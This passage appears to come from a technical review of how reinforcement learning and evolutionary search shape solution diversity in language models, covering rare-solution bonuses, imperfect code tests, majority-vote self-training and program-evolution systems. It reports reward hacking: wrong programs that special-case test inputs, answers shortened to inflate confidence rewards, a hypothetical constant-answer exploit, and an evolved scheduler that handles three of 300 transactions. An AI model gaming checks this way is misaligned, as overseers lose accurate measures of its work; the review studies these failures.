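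Huang and colleagues report accuracy averaged over four attempts per problem, which estimates pass@1. Their largest gain over the strongest baseline was 13.4 points on AIME 2026, where the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for the baseline, a difference of 16 answers out of 120. Across four benchmarks, the gains were 2.1 to 13.4 points for this model and 1.6 to 3.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. A Phi model gained up to 11.5 points. The two models tested on programming problems improved by about 4 points over DAPO.

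The reported pass@128 gains for Qwen3 were 32.6 points on AIME 2026 and 28.8 on AIME 2025, compared with about 7 points on each test for Qwen2.5-7B.

The prompts alone did not produce these gains. Adding them to GRPO left Qwen3's score on AIME 2026 at 43.3%, and adding them to DAPO lowered it from 43.3% to 36.6%. The balancing term appears to be essential, but a stronger model supplied the methods being balanced, so the experiment does not show how well balancing would work if the trained model had to discover them itself.

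### How the methods compare

All four methods restrict the reward for variety to correct answers, but they define rarity differently and so favour different mixes:

| Method | Measure of rarity | Mix it favours among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| UCPO | Current probability of the text | Equal probability for every text |
| Differential smoothing | Starting model's probability of the text | A flatter version of the starting mix |
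| G²RPO | Share of the text's cluster | Equal probability for every cluster |
| Mesh Learning | Growth of a prompted method since the start | Equal growth for every method |

The reported gains are not comparable across methods because the models, training problems and baselines differ. They also come from the groups that proposed the methods, and no other group appears to have published a test of any of the four. The closest thing to an outside test is of an earlier reward for unlikely correct answers, which Andre He, Daniel Fried and Sean Welleck proposed in 2025. Gai and colleagues found that it did well on some tasks but failed on mathematics, though they were not neutral either, since they were comparing it with their own method.

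### What counts as a different solution

Giving every acceptable text the same probability makes strategies with more wordings more common. If one method has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has 100, the first becomes ten times as common as the second. Grouping texts into clusters reduces this problem, but the clustering can mistakenly split one method in two. With two equally good methods, that split moves the target from 50–50 to 67–33.

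A model can also earn the bonus with superficial changes. Lochab and colleagues measured variety as the share of formulas in a correct answer that appear in no other correct answer to the same problem. UCPO raised this share from 0.182 to 0.215 on average, but renaming the variables in a solution would raise it too. Different measures of variety can also move in opposite directions. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes a method whose correct answers had slightly less variety in word pairs than GRPO's, though other results in the paper pointed to more variety in the structure of the reasoning.

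An alternative is to compare how two solutions would change the model. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025) gives extra credit to answers whose gradients point in new directions, and caps the adjustment. In tests on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, this improved both pass@1 and pass@k over methods based on entropy or on embeddings from a separate model. This measure resembles the gradient-based definition of a strategy in Huang and colleagues' theory. But rewording a solution can also change its gradient, so the measure does not guarantee that two solutions use different methods.

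### Paying for worse methods

A bonus can favour unreliable methods even when only correct answers earn it. Suppose method A succeeds 90% of the time and method B 10%, and training cannot change either rate. To get equal numbers of correct answers from each, the model would have to use B for 90% of its attempts, and its accuracy would be only 18%. Under fitness sharing, it would use A for 90% of its attempts and reach 82%. Lochab and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the policy can remove each wrong text without affecting the correct ones. A real model may be unable to separate wrong texts from correct ones when it chooses a method.

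Large bonuses for rare solutions can also make common correct answers less likely. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts are correct and 14 of those are in the same cluster. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.26. With λ = 1.5, G²RPO subtracts 0.70 from each of the 14, so their advantages become negative and the update lowers their probability. The single correct answer in the other cluster gets a large bonus even if it is longer, harder to follow or correct by luck.

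Most of these methods add little computation. UCPO reuses probabilities that GRPO has already calculated, and its training steps took almost the same time as GRPO's. G²RPO has to embed and cluster the answers. Mesh Learning needs a larger model to write the prompts once, and must also evaluate correct answers under the starting model.

### Penalising similarity and counting final answers

A designer can use a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two solutions are, to penalise similarity without dividing solutions into strategies. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) subtracts β Σ k(i, j) pᵢpⱼ from the training objective, where k(i, j) is the similarity of correct solutions i and j, and pᵢ and pⱼ are their probabilities. It also adds an entropy bonus. Under the replicator equation, the penalty lowers the fitness of solution i by 2β Σⱼ k(i, j)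 pⱼ, which is larger when similar solutions are common.

If k is 1 for solutions that use the same method and 0 otherwise, a method with score r and share x has a fitness of r − 2βx. When β = 0.25, methods with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 balance at shares of 60% and 40%. When β is 0.05 or below, the weaker method disappears unless the entropy bonus keeps it. Fitness sharing avoids this because its reward per attempt grows without limit as a strategy becomes rare. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar prove that with some entropy bonus there is exactly one stable mix, and that training with exact gradients reaches it from any starting mix that includes every solution.

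The penalty must stay smaller than the reward for being correct. On a problem with only one valid method, a correct answer has a fitness of 1 − 2β, which falls below a wrong answer's fitness of zero once β exceeds 0.5. A training set usually contains some of these problems, and they limit the penalty's strength on all the others. G²RPO avoids this difficulty because its bonus is zero when there is only one cluster.

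Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested the idea only in a simulation with 12 possible answers, eight of them correct and divided among three methods. The full objective kept all three methods over a wide range of settings, but the entropy bonus alone did too, so the simulation does not show that the kernel is needed to keep them. In a language model, the penalty would require comparing every pair of answers, or 8,128 pairs for a batch of 128. It would also need a kernel that identifies the same method in different words, which is again the problem of defining a strategy.

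Counting final answers avoids that problem. In 2025, Yuda Song, Julia Kempe and Rémi Munos proposed a bonus that shrinks as the model repeats a final answer to the same problem, much like an upper confidence bound for bandit arms. They also proposed penalising repeated answers within a batch. Exact counts take little compute, and the bonus can push a model away from a wrong answer that it keeps giving. Gai and colleagues say that methods of this type often improve pass@k but lower pass@1.

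In most mathematics problems, however, all correct solutions end in the same answer. Solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by factoring or by the quadratic formula gives 2 and 3, so a count of final answers does not distinguish the two methods. In Countdown, the final answer is the whole expression, so the same count would distinguish 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 from 4 × 9 − 5 − 7.

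## Evaluators that make mistakes: unreliable code tests and majority votes

The bonuses for rare solutions depend on the evaluator recognising correct ones, and many evaluators do this imperfectly. A test suite runs a program on only some inputs, so it may pass a program that fails on others. On problems without an answer key, some developers reward a model for giving the answer that is most common among its own attempts. In both cases, selection favours whichever strategy the evaluator accepts, even if it is wrong.

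### A checker with two error rates

*Rate or Fate?* asks how much error GRPO can tolerate. Let TPR be the true-positive rate, the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer, and FPR the false-positive rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Their difference is

J = TPR − FPR.

J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

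Suppose the model gives a wrong answer with probability p. The average reward is then

q = (1 − p) TPR + p FPR = TPR − Jp.

A correct answer earns TPR on average, which is Jp above this average, and a wrong answer earns FPR, which is J(1 − p) below it. GRPO divides both differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(q(1 − q)), so the gap between their advantages is J/σ. With that gap as the difference in fitness, the replicator equation gives

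dp/dt = −(J/σ) p(1 − p).

Wrong answers therefore die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. At J = 0 the average update is zero, leaving only drift. Ordinary gradient steps multiply the update by another factor proportional to p(1 − p), which changes the speed but not the direction.

*Rate or Fate?* trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems. The researchers ran each program on its tests, then flipped the verdict at random with preset probabilities. They did five training runs per setting, each for 1,410 steps with groups of eight and no KL penalty. They measured first-attempt accuracy on 594 other problems with the unaltered tests. The base model scored about 12.8%.

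| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction in every row. The paper's title refers to a stronger prediction, that noise with a positive J changes the rate of learning but not its fate. The runs were too short to test this, because the noisy ones had not caught up when training stopped.

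The paper predicts that, in the long run, wrong answers disappear faster if the checker never rejects a correct one, but of the two rows with J = 0.3, the one with that setting did worse. The same equation can explain this result, because σ depends on the model's current accuracy. At 12.8% accuracy and with groups of eight, the advantage gap is about 25% larger when the checker rejects 70% of correct programs than when it accepts 70% of wrong ones.

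### A wrong strategy that passes every time

The derivation assumes that all wrong strategies pass the checker equally often. Random flips make this true by construction, so the experiment couldn't test the assumption. With a real test suite, one kind of wrong program may pass every time while most others fail.

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct programs. One wrong strategy, such as special-casing the inputs that the tests use, always passes, and all other wrong programs pass 10% of the time. The replicator equation in separate rounds, with the pass rate as fitness, gives these shares:

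| Round | Correct | Wrong, always passes | Other wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 70% | 13% | 17% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 81% | 19% | 0.2% | −0.09 |
| 17 | 50% | 50% | 0% | −0.10 |
| 61 | 1% | 99% | 0% | −0.10 |

Accuracy rises from 30% to 81% and then falls to almost zero, although J was 0.74 at the start. The false-positive rate is an average over the wrong answers that the model currently writes. Selection removes the wrong answers that rarely pass, so the average rises and J turns negative. *Rate or Fate?* allows for error rates that change over time, and J still correctly shows whether accuracy is rising or falling at each moment. But measuring J only before training doesn't reliably predict the outcome.

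The takeover also depends on the checker rejecting some correct programs. If the checker accepted every correct program, the deceptive strategy could at best tie with the correct one. The ordinary gradient would then favour the correct strategy, because it is the more common of the two in this example.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, makes the same distinction between *random* errors, which depend on nothing about the answer except whether it is correct, and *systematic* errors, which depend on some other property, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger a systematic error. The review calls a false positive *exploitable* if the model produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested hand-designed systematic errors on a simple task. The errors led to slower learning, a plateau or collapse,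 and neither the overall error rate nor J predicted well which of these would happen.

Random errors do much less harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training on programming problems with randomly flipped unit-test results. In one version, each flip affected every attempt in a group, but the researchers drew new flips whenever a problem came up again, so no strategy could benefit from them for long. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), RLVR tolerates up to 15% of such noise with little loss.

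*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tests the more worrying case, in which a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. It compares models trained with an ordinary suite and a stricter one, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. By step 400, the model trained on the stricter tests was ahead by only 0.2 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.4 to 0.7). The share of wrong programs that earned a reward stayed flat, so the model did not learn to exploit the persistent errors. One possible reason is that each faulty test let through a different mistake, so no single strategy earned undeserved rewards on many problems. The result may not hold for longer training or for models that are better at finding such a strategy.

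### Rewarding agreement with the majority

In 2025, Zuo and colleagues proposed *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), which needs no answer key. The model answers a problem many times, and TTRL treats the most common final answer as correct, giving a reward of 1 to every attempt that matches it. The reward for an answer therefore depends on how common it is, which is a case of positive frequency dependence.

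He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse the effect of such an update. If the majority answer has probability p and a KL penalty of strength β ties the new policy to the current one, the best new policy gives that answer the probability

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This is the exponential tilt again, with a reward of 1 for one answer and 0 for the rest. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). At β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three rounds. If the penalty tied the policy to the starting model instead, the answer would stay at 64% after the first round.

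He and colleagues prove that the initial majority answer ends up with all the probability, whether or not it is right. They assume that this answer stays the majority and that its probability rises in every round. A rising probability could still level off below 100%, so the conclusion also requires updates that stay reasonably close to the ideal ones.

Luck can decide which answer becomes the most probable. Suppose the correct answer has 45% of the probability, one wrong answer has 40%, and the rest is scattered. In a vote of 64 attempts, the wrong answer wins about a third of the time. If it wins, one ideal update at β = 1 raises its probability to 64% and lowers the correct answer's to 27%, so the correct answer has little chance of winning another vote.

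Majority vote is a perfect checker (J = 1) on problems where the majority is right. Where the majority is wrong, J is negative because the vote rejects every correct answer and accepts some wrong ones. Overall accuracy can still improve. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on half of its problems. On the other half, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. If training makes the model always give its majority answer, first-attempt accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, while pass@8 falls from 92% to 50%.

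### Accuracy rises and then falls

He et al. trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 competition problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the model's answers to the same problem increasingly agreed with each other, but the majority votes became less accurate and its test scores fell.

They then compared five rewards that a model can derive from its own output, including the majority vote and measures of its confidence. For each reward, they varied the sampling temperature, the size of the update batches, the KL penalty and the number of attempts per problem. Nearly all settings produced the same rise and fall, and even the most stable ones collapsed within roughly 1,000 steps.

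A confidence reward is also a reward for popularity. If an answer earns the logarithm of its own probability, the replicator equation becomes

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (ln xᵢ − Σₖ xₖ ln xₖ).

This is the mutation term from Boltzmann exploration with its sign reversed, so it moves probability from rare answers to common ones.

To see the effect on individual problems, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems from MATH-500, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model only became more certain of the answer it had initially preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, it switched from a wrong answer to the right one twice and from the right answer to a wrong one once.

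Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, found a similar pattern in programming. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of four confidence rewards and, for comparison, with GRPO and real tests. With one confidence reward, the model reached 16.6% on a programming benchmark by step 30, compared with 15.4% for GRPO at step 100, but scores under all four then levelled off or declined. The worst fell to 9.3% by step 200. Answers under the confidence rewards shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, while those under GRPO remained at about 5,300. Training had favoured short answers because they raised the model's confidence, however hard the problem. Starting with a confidence reward and then switching to real tests gave no significant benefit over using the tests throughout.

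Sharpening the initial favourites cannot explain the whole fall, because in the example above it raises accuracy to 50% and leaves it there. He and colleagues trained seven models on majority votes until the reward was right less than 1% of the time, which took between 34 and 383 steps. Many votes that were right at the start must have become wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the majority never changes.

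A strategy that works on every problem could cause this collapse. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that if a model answered "0" to every mathematics problem, each vote would be unanimous and every attempt would earn the full reward. This strategy earns more reward than real attempts to solve the problems, which sometimes disagree, and it spreads between problems through the parameters they share. It resembles the wrong program that always passes its tests. A faulty reward is not the only cause of collapse, however, because the late collapse that Lin observed in competitive programming happened under a fixed grader.

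Of the seven models, those that lasted longest before collapsing also gained most from ordinary training on true answers. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed after 40 steps and gained 1.0 point on AIME 2024 from ordinary training, while a Qwen3 model of the same size lasted 383 steps and gained 17.1 points.

### Small sets of problems

Training remained stable when He and colleagues used 32 or 128 problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the comparison between 32 and 512 problems with three seeds and got the same result each time. The small sets also changed the model less. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

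GRPO makes no update when all the answers in a group agree, which may explain part of the difference. With 32 problems, the votes quickly became nearly unanimous, while a larger set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers differ. However, all these runs lasted 600 steps, and the most stable settings on the full set ran for about 1,000 steps without collapsing, so the experiment doesn't show that small sets are safe indefinitely.

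In one test, nearly all the initial majority answers on the 32 training problems were wrong, but training still raised accuracy on AIME 2024. So training with wrong majority votes does not necessarily make a model less accurate on other problems.

### Why wrong votes can give the right update

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for this and challenges the idea that what the model learns on each problem depends mainly on that problem's own vote. A training step adds up the gradients from many problems and applies the sum to shared parameters. In the batches the paper examined, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does harm only if the errors from many problems push the parameters in a common direction.

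If the errors are unrelated, their sum grows only as the square root of the number of problems. The useful parts of the gradients share a direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of problems. In a large enough batch, the errors become negligible compared with the useful signal, however common they are. If the errors also share a direction, their sum grows as fast as the useful signal, and a larger batch doesn't help.

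To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed one update from the majority vote and another from the true answers, using the same attempts. They then measured the cosine between the two expected updates, corrected for sampling noise. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative value means the vote-based update moves the model the wrong way. For all five models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error.

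They also altered the true rewards on purpose, either at random or by a rule that rejected the longest correct answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones:

| Share of rewards changed | Cosine, changed at random | Cosine, changed by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The estimates slightly above 1 are sampling error. Flipping a share ε of the rewards at random multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε, which is J for a checker whose two error rates are both ε. Random errors shrink the expected update without changing its direction, as *Rate or Fate?* predicts. Errors that follow a common rule can reverse its direction even at the same error rate. A confidence reward had a cosine of 0.90, which is consistent with that reward's tendency to favour the same kind of answer on every problem.

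Training on majority votes can even correct wrong majority answers. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which were not used in this training. At the start, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. An account that treats each problem separately cannot explain this result.

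The updates agree only locally, though. By step 20, majority-vote accuracy with 64 attempts had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% in the model trained on votes, but to 84.5% in the one trained on true answers. The vote errors from successive steps were also slightly aligned, so they accumulated a little faster than a random walk. Twenty steps is early in the process that He and colleagues describe. Errors may cancel at first, until a shared error, such as a preference for short or identical answers, becomes common enough to dominate.

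Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail when a model revisits the same problems until its errors add up. The small-set runs seem to contradict this, since the model revisited 32 problems hundreds of times without a general collapse. Both can be true if repetition makes the model settle on wrong answers to those problems but produces too few further updates to damage its performance on others.

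### How correct answers disappear

A model can lose correct answers on individual problems while its average accuracy improves. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed three models trained on their own majority votes. Across the models and benchmarks in the main analysis, performance got worse on 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Another 44.5% were solved at the start and stayed solved.

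The losses were concentrated in the weakest model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse at 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.8% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The Llama model must still have been able to solve many of those problems, but less reliably, although Lin and colleagues describe them as going from correct to incorrect. If it could no longer solve any of them, its accuracy would be at most 46.2%, but its accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

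On the problems that the Llama model eventually got wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at first but almost none by the last third of training. Once a wrong answer had taken over, the model rarely recovered. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer still competes, the *extinction window*.

They propose the *flip rate* as a warning sign that needs no answer key. It is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. The flip rate typically rises while the majority shifts between answers and drops once one answer dominates, and this drop came before accuracy fell. On MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of the Llama model's attempts while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had dropped. But the flip rate also drops when a model settles on correct answers, so it can show that the majority answers have settled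 but not whether they are correct.

TTRL-Guard uses the flip rate in three ways. It reduces rewards while the vote is unstable, gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips some updates on problems where the vote was once contested but has since settled. Average first-attempt accuracy over four benchmarks was 29.2% for the Llama model, compared with 24.1% under plain majority voting, and 59.7% for Qwen3, compared with 57.6%. The minority reward is a mild form of negative frequency dependence, but it doesn't protect answers that have fallen below a quarter of the votes.

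### Evidence from outside the vote

A majority vote cannot reveal an error that most attempts share. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a second language model to turn each solution into Python code and run it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra votes. With three votes for each verified solution, five verified correct answers would beat nine unverified wrong ones by 15 to 9.

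The gains over plain majority voting were larger on harder problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model improved from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, but only from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. Running code catches arithmetic errors, but it may confirm a solution that misreads the problem, because the code is based on the same misreading.

Checking is most useful where it is much easier than solving, as in Countdown puzzles. He and colleagues had small Qwen3 models judge their own answers to these, which worked much better than a confidence reward. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking. Accuracy then recovered, and the share of truly correct answers rose throughout.

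*SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026) avoids voting on the original problems. Instead, a model that handles both images and text writes practice questions similar to the test questions, choosing each answer first and then creating an image to match it. Fine-tuning on these examples improved scores on 17 benchmarks by an average of 6.4%, compared with 0.6% for TTRL. An image that doesn't match its intended answer can still introduce errors, so the model checks the images before training on them.

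### Selecting by majority and rewarding novelty

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EVOL-RL, which keeps the majority vote but also rewards varied reasoning. The method converts the reasoning in each attempt into an embedding and measures how similar it is to the reasoning in the other attempts. An attempt whose answer matches the majority earns between 0.5 and 1, and any other attempt earns between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, more unusual reasoning earns more, but an attempt that disagrees with the majority always earns less than one that agrees.

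Suppose six of eight attempts reach the same answer, five by nearly the same method and one by a different method. Under plain majority voting with GRPO, each of the six has an advantage of 0.58, so the common method gets five times as much total credit as the other. Under EVOL-RL, if the remaining two attempts receive rewards of −1 and −0.5, each of the five similar attempts has an advantage of 0.41 and the different one has 1.22. The common method then gets only 1.7 times as much total credit, so its lead still grows, but more slowly.

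EVOL-RL also adds a token-entropy bonus and a higher upper limit on probability increases, as in DAPO. Zhou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the MATH-500 problems without their answers and tested it on two competitions:

| Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
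| Majority vote (TTRL) | 10.0% | 28.0% | 7.2% | 29.9% |
| EVOL-RL | 19.0% | 43.2% | 16.1% | 41.9% |
| EVOL-RL without novelty reward | 12.1% | 27.0% | 11.1% | 34.8% |
| EVOL-RL without entropy bonus and higher limit | 12.8% | 38.8% | 12.5% | 37.4% |

The novelty reward made the largest difference to pass@16 here. When the model trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, removing the entropy bonus or the higher limit lowered several measures more than removing the novelty reward did, so the novelty reward alone does not explain the gains.

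Token entropy and answer length fell sharply at the start under both plain majority voting and EVOL-RL. They stayed low under majority voting but later recovered under EVOL-RL, along with accuracy on AIME 2025, so the early narrowing had made alternatives rare without eliminating them.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one attempt was right on problems where the majority was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under plain majority voting and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. These correct answers still received lower rewards than the wrong majority answers, since the reward ranges do not overlap, so the rewards on those problems cannot have favoured them directly. The entropy bonus may have kept the model generating them, or the model may have improved through updates on other problems, as in the experiments by Wilson and colleagues.

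A theorem in the paper shows that a small enough reward for dissimilar solutions keeps every correct method in use at the optimum without admitting wrong answers. The theorem assumes that the evaluator marks answers accurately, so it supports adding a novelty reward to ordinary RLVR more directly than to majority voting. With an answer key, adding all three components to GRPO raised pass@16 by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and by 9.0 points on AIME 2025.

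## Language models that rewrite text and evolve programs

Some self-improvement loops leave the model's weights unchanged and feed its output back as the next input, so progress accumulates in the prompt or in a stored collection of programs. Because the model stays the same, researchers can switch off the evaluator and see how repeated rewriting affects variety without selection.

### Rewriting without an evaluator

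In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) gave a language model a small program that steers an agent around a grid. They asked the model to change the program, then to change the result, and so on for 300 changes. They kept every valid change without scoring the programs. Combining 50 wordings of the instruction with three starting programs gave 150 chains.

Gurkan and colleagues also recorded each program's *skeleton*, its arrangement of loops and conditions without the details. Replacing "turn left" with "turn right" makes a new program with the same skeleton, so skeletons can serve as strategies here. In 87% of the chains, the model used fewer than 20 skeletons, so over 93% of its changes returned to a skeleton the chain had already visited. Most chains found few new programs after the first 50 to 100 changes, and short cycles were common.

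For comparison, they ran 150 chains with a classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code. They also repeated four of the instructions in 30 chains each:

| Source of the changes | Different programs per chain | Different skeletons per chain |
|---|---|---|
| Classical random mutation | about 270 | about 143 |
| Model asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
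| Model asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model asked for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Model asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

The comparison is not quite fair to the model, because the classical operator can replace most of a program in one step, while three of these instructions ask for small changes. A model that changes one detail at a time will keep the skeleton. But small steps don't explain why the model returns to identical programs. The example program in the paper has seven details that can vary, which allows 9,216 programs with the same skeleton. Changing one detail at random would offer 19 options at every step and would mostly lead to new programs, but the model found only about 50 programs in 300 changes.

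A language model is a biased source of mutation, and its bias can work against selection. The replicator-mutator equation can model this bias. When all strategies have equal fitness, copying errors alone determine the final mix. Suppose a model turns method A into method B in 20% of its rewrites, and B into A in 1%. A then ends up with about 5% of the population, even if the population is infinitely large. If an evaluator favours A, A must multiply 1.25 times as fast as B just to make up for the copies it loses.

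The strength of this bias is hard to predict. Instructions with similar meanings gave very different results, and so did different models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each combination of model and instruction, and both models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

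Gurkan and colleagues review studies that find similar behaviour in text and images. Models that repeatedly paraphrase a text often end up alternating between two versions. When each model in a chain rewrites the previous one's text, properties such as toxicity and difficulty move towards typical levels, though the content may not narrow in the same way. Arend Hintze and colleagues alternated between generating a picture from a description and describing the picture, and their 700 runs ended in 12 common visual motifs. Because separate runs reached the same few endpoints, running many independent copies of such a loop may not restore the variety that each one loses.

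Studies of *self-refinement*, in which a model criticises its own answer and then revises it, have mostly measured the quality of the answers. Aman Madaan and colleagues reported in 2023 that people and automatic judges generally preferred the revised answers to the first drafts. Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on reasoning problems fell when models corrected themselves without outside feedback. Neither result shows whether revision makes a model's answers more alike.

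### Program search, step by step

Adding an evaluator to the rewriting loop turns it into a search for better programs. Each round has four steps.

1. Choose: the search picks one or more parent programs from a database.
2. Change: a language model receives the parents in a prompt and writes a new version.
3. Score: the evaluator runs the new program and measures the result.
4. Store: the search adds the program to the database if it works, and the next round begins.

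Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) established this method with FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch puts two parent programs in each prompt, labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, and has the model write version 2. With about a million samples per problem, it found a larger set of points in eight dimensions with no three in a line than any known before.

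How fast one lineage takes over depends on the choice of parents. In *greedy* search, the best program so far is the only parent, so every new program descends from it. Under less extreme rules, one lineage can still take over quickly. For example, if a database holds 100 programs and each round keeps the better half and copies it, a single program whose descendants always outrank the others fills the database in seven rounds.

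A model can replace a program's whole method in one edit, so a single lineage can contain several strategies. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four search systems, each with 100 iterations. They took 36 moments when a run had found a new best program and gave a model the same prompt again, ten times for each moment. The typical replay produced a different program with about three quarters of the original score, so one parent can have quite varied offspring.

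The most common edits in these runs adjusted numerical settings. Only about one edit in ten changed the program's overall design, although design changes were more likely than other edits to improve the score. Pelleriti and colleagues also gave an automatic tuner 24 trials to adjust the numerical settings of programs from partway through a run. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run, so in those cases the later search had gained little beyond what tuning an earlier program could provide.

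In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Some of these repeats may be routine lines that many edits would restore. Even so, the pattern resembles the one in the unscored chains, and selection evidently doesn't prevent it.

Fast takeover by one strategy is especially harmful when the evaluator makes mistakes. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, checked the winning programs on a task that involves scheduling 300 database transactions. One program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked programs and over a third of all candidates used this trick.

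### Devices that keep other lineages alive

FunSearch divides its database into *islands*, separate populations whose programs never share a prompt. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, then restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. A lineage can spread between islands only at these resets, so less frequent resets delay its takeover. Suppose there are ten islands and luck alone decides which survive. The chance that two islands descend from different original islands then falls by 16% at each reset and halves in about 16 hours. A consistently better lineage spreads faster.

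Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have the same scores on every test input. To choose a parent, it first picks a group, favouring high scores, and then picks a program from that group. If 90 programs share one pattern of scores and ten share another with the same total, each group supplies half of the parents. As in fitness sharing, programs that score alike split their group's chance of being chosen. However, two different methods that give identical scores still fall into the same group.

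Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that their ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, support including each component. The variation between runs also shows why separate populations, called islands, might help. Only four of 140 runs found the record-size set in eight dimensions, so even a search with islands usually got stuck below that size.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, combines islands with an archive of different kinds of program. Its open-source counterpart, OpenEvolve, uses *MAP-Elites*, which sorts programs into a grid and keeps only the best program in each cell. *RankEvolve* (2026) describes a version in which one axis of the grid is a program's length and the other is its difference from the rest of the population. A weak program can survive indefinitely if no better one is assigned to its cell.

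Such a grid preserves different methods only if its axes distinguish them. Two different algorithms of similar length may compete for one cell, and longer and shorter versions of the same algorithm can occupy several. The programs in the grid may also all descend from one program. AlphaEvolve's published ablations removed the evolutionary loop as a whole, so they don't show how much the archive contributed.

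*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) filters programs before testing them. It converts each new program into an embedding and compares it with those of the other programs on its island. If the similarity to any of them exceeds 0.95, a language model decides whether the difference is meaningful. Rejecting a near-duplicate saves an evaluation and keeps copies from crowding the database, but a copy with renamed variables might still pass if its embedding changes enough.

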